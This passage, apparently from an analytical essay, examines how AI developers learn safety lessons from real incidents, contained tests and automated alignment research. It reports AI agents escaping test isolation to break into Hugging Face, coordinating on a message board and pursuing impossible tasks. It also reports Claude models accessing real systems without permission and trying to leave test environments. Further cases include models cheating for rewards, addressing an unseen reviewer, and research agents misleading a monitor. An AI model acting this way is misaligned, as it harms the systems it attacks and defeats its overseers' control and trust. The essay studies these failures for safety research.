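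This is good evidence for learning from exposure, and the exposure was small. OpenAI reports that doing better on the tests built from real failures led to safer behaviour in use. It concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover everything, but it sells access to its models and so has an interest in that conclusion. Its main example is also doubtful. The hour-long attempt happened during an internal evaluation, in which the model posted its results on a public website despite instructions to use only an internal channel. A sealed copy of the same evaluation, run for just as long, might have revealed the same persistence.

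The episode also shows safety knowledge losing its value. Restrictions that were adequate while models gave up easily were no longer enough for a more persistent model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, got online, shared what they found on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the agents were looking for a way to pass the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported on it in *Brief independent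 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), who works at Redwood Research, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board.

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the attack: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

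The company is now building more isolated test environments and restricting internet access. It requires monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, whenever its most capable models use tools in training or evaluation. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New training rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

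Much of the evidence for these changes existed before the attack. OpenAI later found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. One of its teams had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these discoveries were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In a new test, the software and instructions that normally surround a model in ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer.

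These claims benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI used what it knew about the attack to improve the monitors for its review and designed the new test afterwards. The outside check does not establish whether the claims are right, because OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). That period excludes the training in May and June, when most of the warning signs appeared.

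Much of the lesson was that OpenAI had not used protections it already had. It published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The account recommends close monitoring, yet OpenAI had not been running its chain-of-thought monitors on the tests that led to the attack. Knowledge lowers costs as soon as it exists in Goulder and Mathai's model, but in a company somebody also has to apply it everywhere it is needed.

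### Exposure without anyone looking

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. All three happened during security tests in which an outside partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter that the earliest took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January.

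Anthropic had run these risks for up to seven months without learning anything from them. A developer that cites learning as a reason to accept risk therefore has to show that it would notice a failure.

Anthropic's review also shows that one company can learn from another's exposure. If developers share what they find, they can all learn from a single incident, and the industry needs less total exposure than if each had to learn from its own mistakes.

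Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped external security tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to leave a test environment, and moved high-risk security tests to stronger isolation. It asked outside testers to verify the isolation before each evaluation and confirm that the tasks can be solved. It then resumed the security tests and most of the training, but some environments were still waiting for review on 31 August.

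Most of the knowledge came from the earlier incidents rather than from restraint. The pause gave staff time to act on that knowledge while the company ran less risk.

### What contained tests can find

Anthropic's best evidence for contained testing comes from watching models during training. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, tended to cheat on tasks. The company noticed this only late in training and has been building tools to detect such behaviour since. In February 2026, staff saw a model in training write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and continued from an earlier version.

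In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments, including tasks that encouraged cheating and tasks that did not work.

Anthropic later tested whether such flaws could explain the summer's incidents. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, then placed it in simulated versions of several situations, one based on the OpenAI attack. The model attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did. The experiment identified a plausible cause without putting anyone at risk, but it relied on details that OpenAI had shared about a real attack.

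The same is true of the tests that Anthropic built after its own incidents. In its September assessment, Anthropic says it had not anticipated these incidents in its earlier tests. It had never run a security exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. Once it knew to build one, it could easily produce the behaviour. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 simulated runs.

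So a contained test could probably have taught Anthropic much of what it learned if someone had thought of the scenario, but it took a real-world mistake to suggest it. Other tests deliberately borrow from real use. A study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* gives an automated auditor resources from real deployment and measures how easily its tests can still be told apart from real deployment.

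In every simulated run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. The test therefore can't establish how often a model would take such an action against a target it believed was real.

Contained tests still carry some hazard. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models all began in tests that were meant to be isolated, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. The earlier example is based on the assumption that a restricted trial carries a tenth of the hazard of an open release, and these cases don't provide a better estimate.

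### Automated research on existing models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied whether AI agents can do safety research themselves. They chose ten known failures, including deceiving users, flattering the user's opinions, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to find a training method that reduced it in a small, freely available model.

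The agents read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up and submitted the code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved it, they trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see each other's results and continued until scores stopped improving, for at most 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

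The score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes. A method that raises a model from 60 to 90 percent on a test closes three quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, which favors similar progress on every test. Closing 80 percent of the gap on one test and 20 percent on another gives 40 percent, and no improvement on any one test makes the whole score zero. The team rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

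The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen using that test still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and did well in nearly all of another set of simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for every failure, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85 percent of the gap on average and the human ideas 20 percent, but Anthropic puts the best automated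 method only 20 percent ahead of the best human one.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and could do so only by writing training data. After about 60 hours, its best set of about 2,400 examples gave the model an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that same score, so the result is weaker evidence of general safety than the main experiments provide.

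The study is the strongest case here for research as a source of safety knowledge, because it needed no public release and no accident, though it did need Opus 4.8. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents that outperformed people at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. That project also needed capable models but no public release or accident. In both cases, somebody had to accept the risk of building the models before the models could do any research.

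Whether this counts as research or exposure depends on the date of the decision. A developer that already has Opus 4.8 has already taken the risk of creating it, so using it for safety work adds only the risk of running it. But for a society deciding a year earlier whether to allow such a model, the research it would make possible was one of the benefits of taking the risk. The climate models have no close equivalent, because better research on solar cells doesn't require burning more coal.

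How much this matters depends on how much worse a weaker model would have done, but Chen and colleagues did not give the same ten problems to older models. Testing them would help measure how quickly research productivity rises with capability, which affects the best date for a pause in Gan's model.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 research attempts. Most involved agents resubmitting an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and in some cases, agents tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 produced a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that future agents may try harder to avoid detection.

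The agents also need a test to improve on, so they cannot work on failures that nobody has yet identified. The first version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later version limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, describes a greater danger in research that is hard to check. Automated researchers may make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, which would leave a developer confident in an unsafe system.

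### Progress that nobody aimed for

The clearest candidate for learning that comes with time is a fall in what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Anthropic's models from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 6, while its newest, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, average below 2. Anthropic had not tracked this behaviour closely until it investigated the incidents.

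The fall in biased reasoning probably came from other safety work. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduces the behaviour, and it suspects that this explains part of the fall. Someone worried only about biased reasoning could have waited, but if every developer had done so, there might have been no improvement.

Nor was the improvement steady. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, and the later Mythos 5 about 4.

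### What a measurement would need

All of these cases are companies' accounts of their own work, and they include only failures that somebody noticed. They show that each source can produce useful knowledge, but they do not show how much a unit of exposure or a month of research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

Measuring that requires a scale for hazard. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Such words cannot be added up or charged to an allowance. Test results are more precise, but they disagree about how much safer a newer model is:

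| Behaviour in Anthropic's simulations | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in a security exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the test environment | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If hazard were proportional to these rates, Opus 5 would be 2.6 times as safe as Mythos 5 by the first test, 3.9 times as safe by the second and equally safe by the third. OpenAI's hundredfold figure is even harder to interpret. At the pace of research in Gan's main scenario, lowering the hazard that much would take more than four years. The test measures one kind of behaviour in one setting, and ChatGPT's ordinary software is unlikely to give that much protection against catastrophe.

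A good score may also mean that a developer has fixed only the failures already seen. METR wants investigations to determine whether a developer's countermeasures would address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

A measurement also requires deployment and research to vary separately. They usually grow together, which creates the same bias that Nordhaus found in learning rates for energy. The pauses of 2026 were an exception, because companies ran fewer risky systems while doing more safety work. But the companies paused because something had gone wrong, and they moved staff to safety at the same time, so a later improvement could have several causes.

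An experiment could better measure what exposure to real incidents adds to research. A company could randomly assign researchers to two groups, giving one the records of real incidents and the other only the results of contained tests. Both groups would build monitors, and the company would compare the monitors on a later incident that neither group had seen.

Chen and colleagues have run a simple version of such a comparison with automated researchers. On the flattery task, removing the survey of earlier research reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. They treat these results as suggestive because each comes from a single run. The same set-up could withhold incident records instead, although published research already contains much of what people have learned from past failures.

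Finally, researchers need to test whether a method still works on stronger models, because a later pause can be better than an early one if knowledge fades. Chen and colleagues tried larger models but did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training. A direct test would apply a safeguard unchanged to the next generation of models. If the safeguard cut failures by half in one model and by only a quarter in its successor, about 40 percent of its value would have carried over on Gan's scale, where each halving of the hazard adds the same amount of knowledge.
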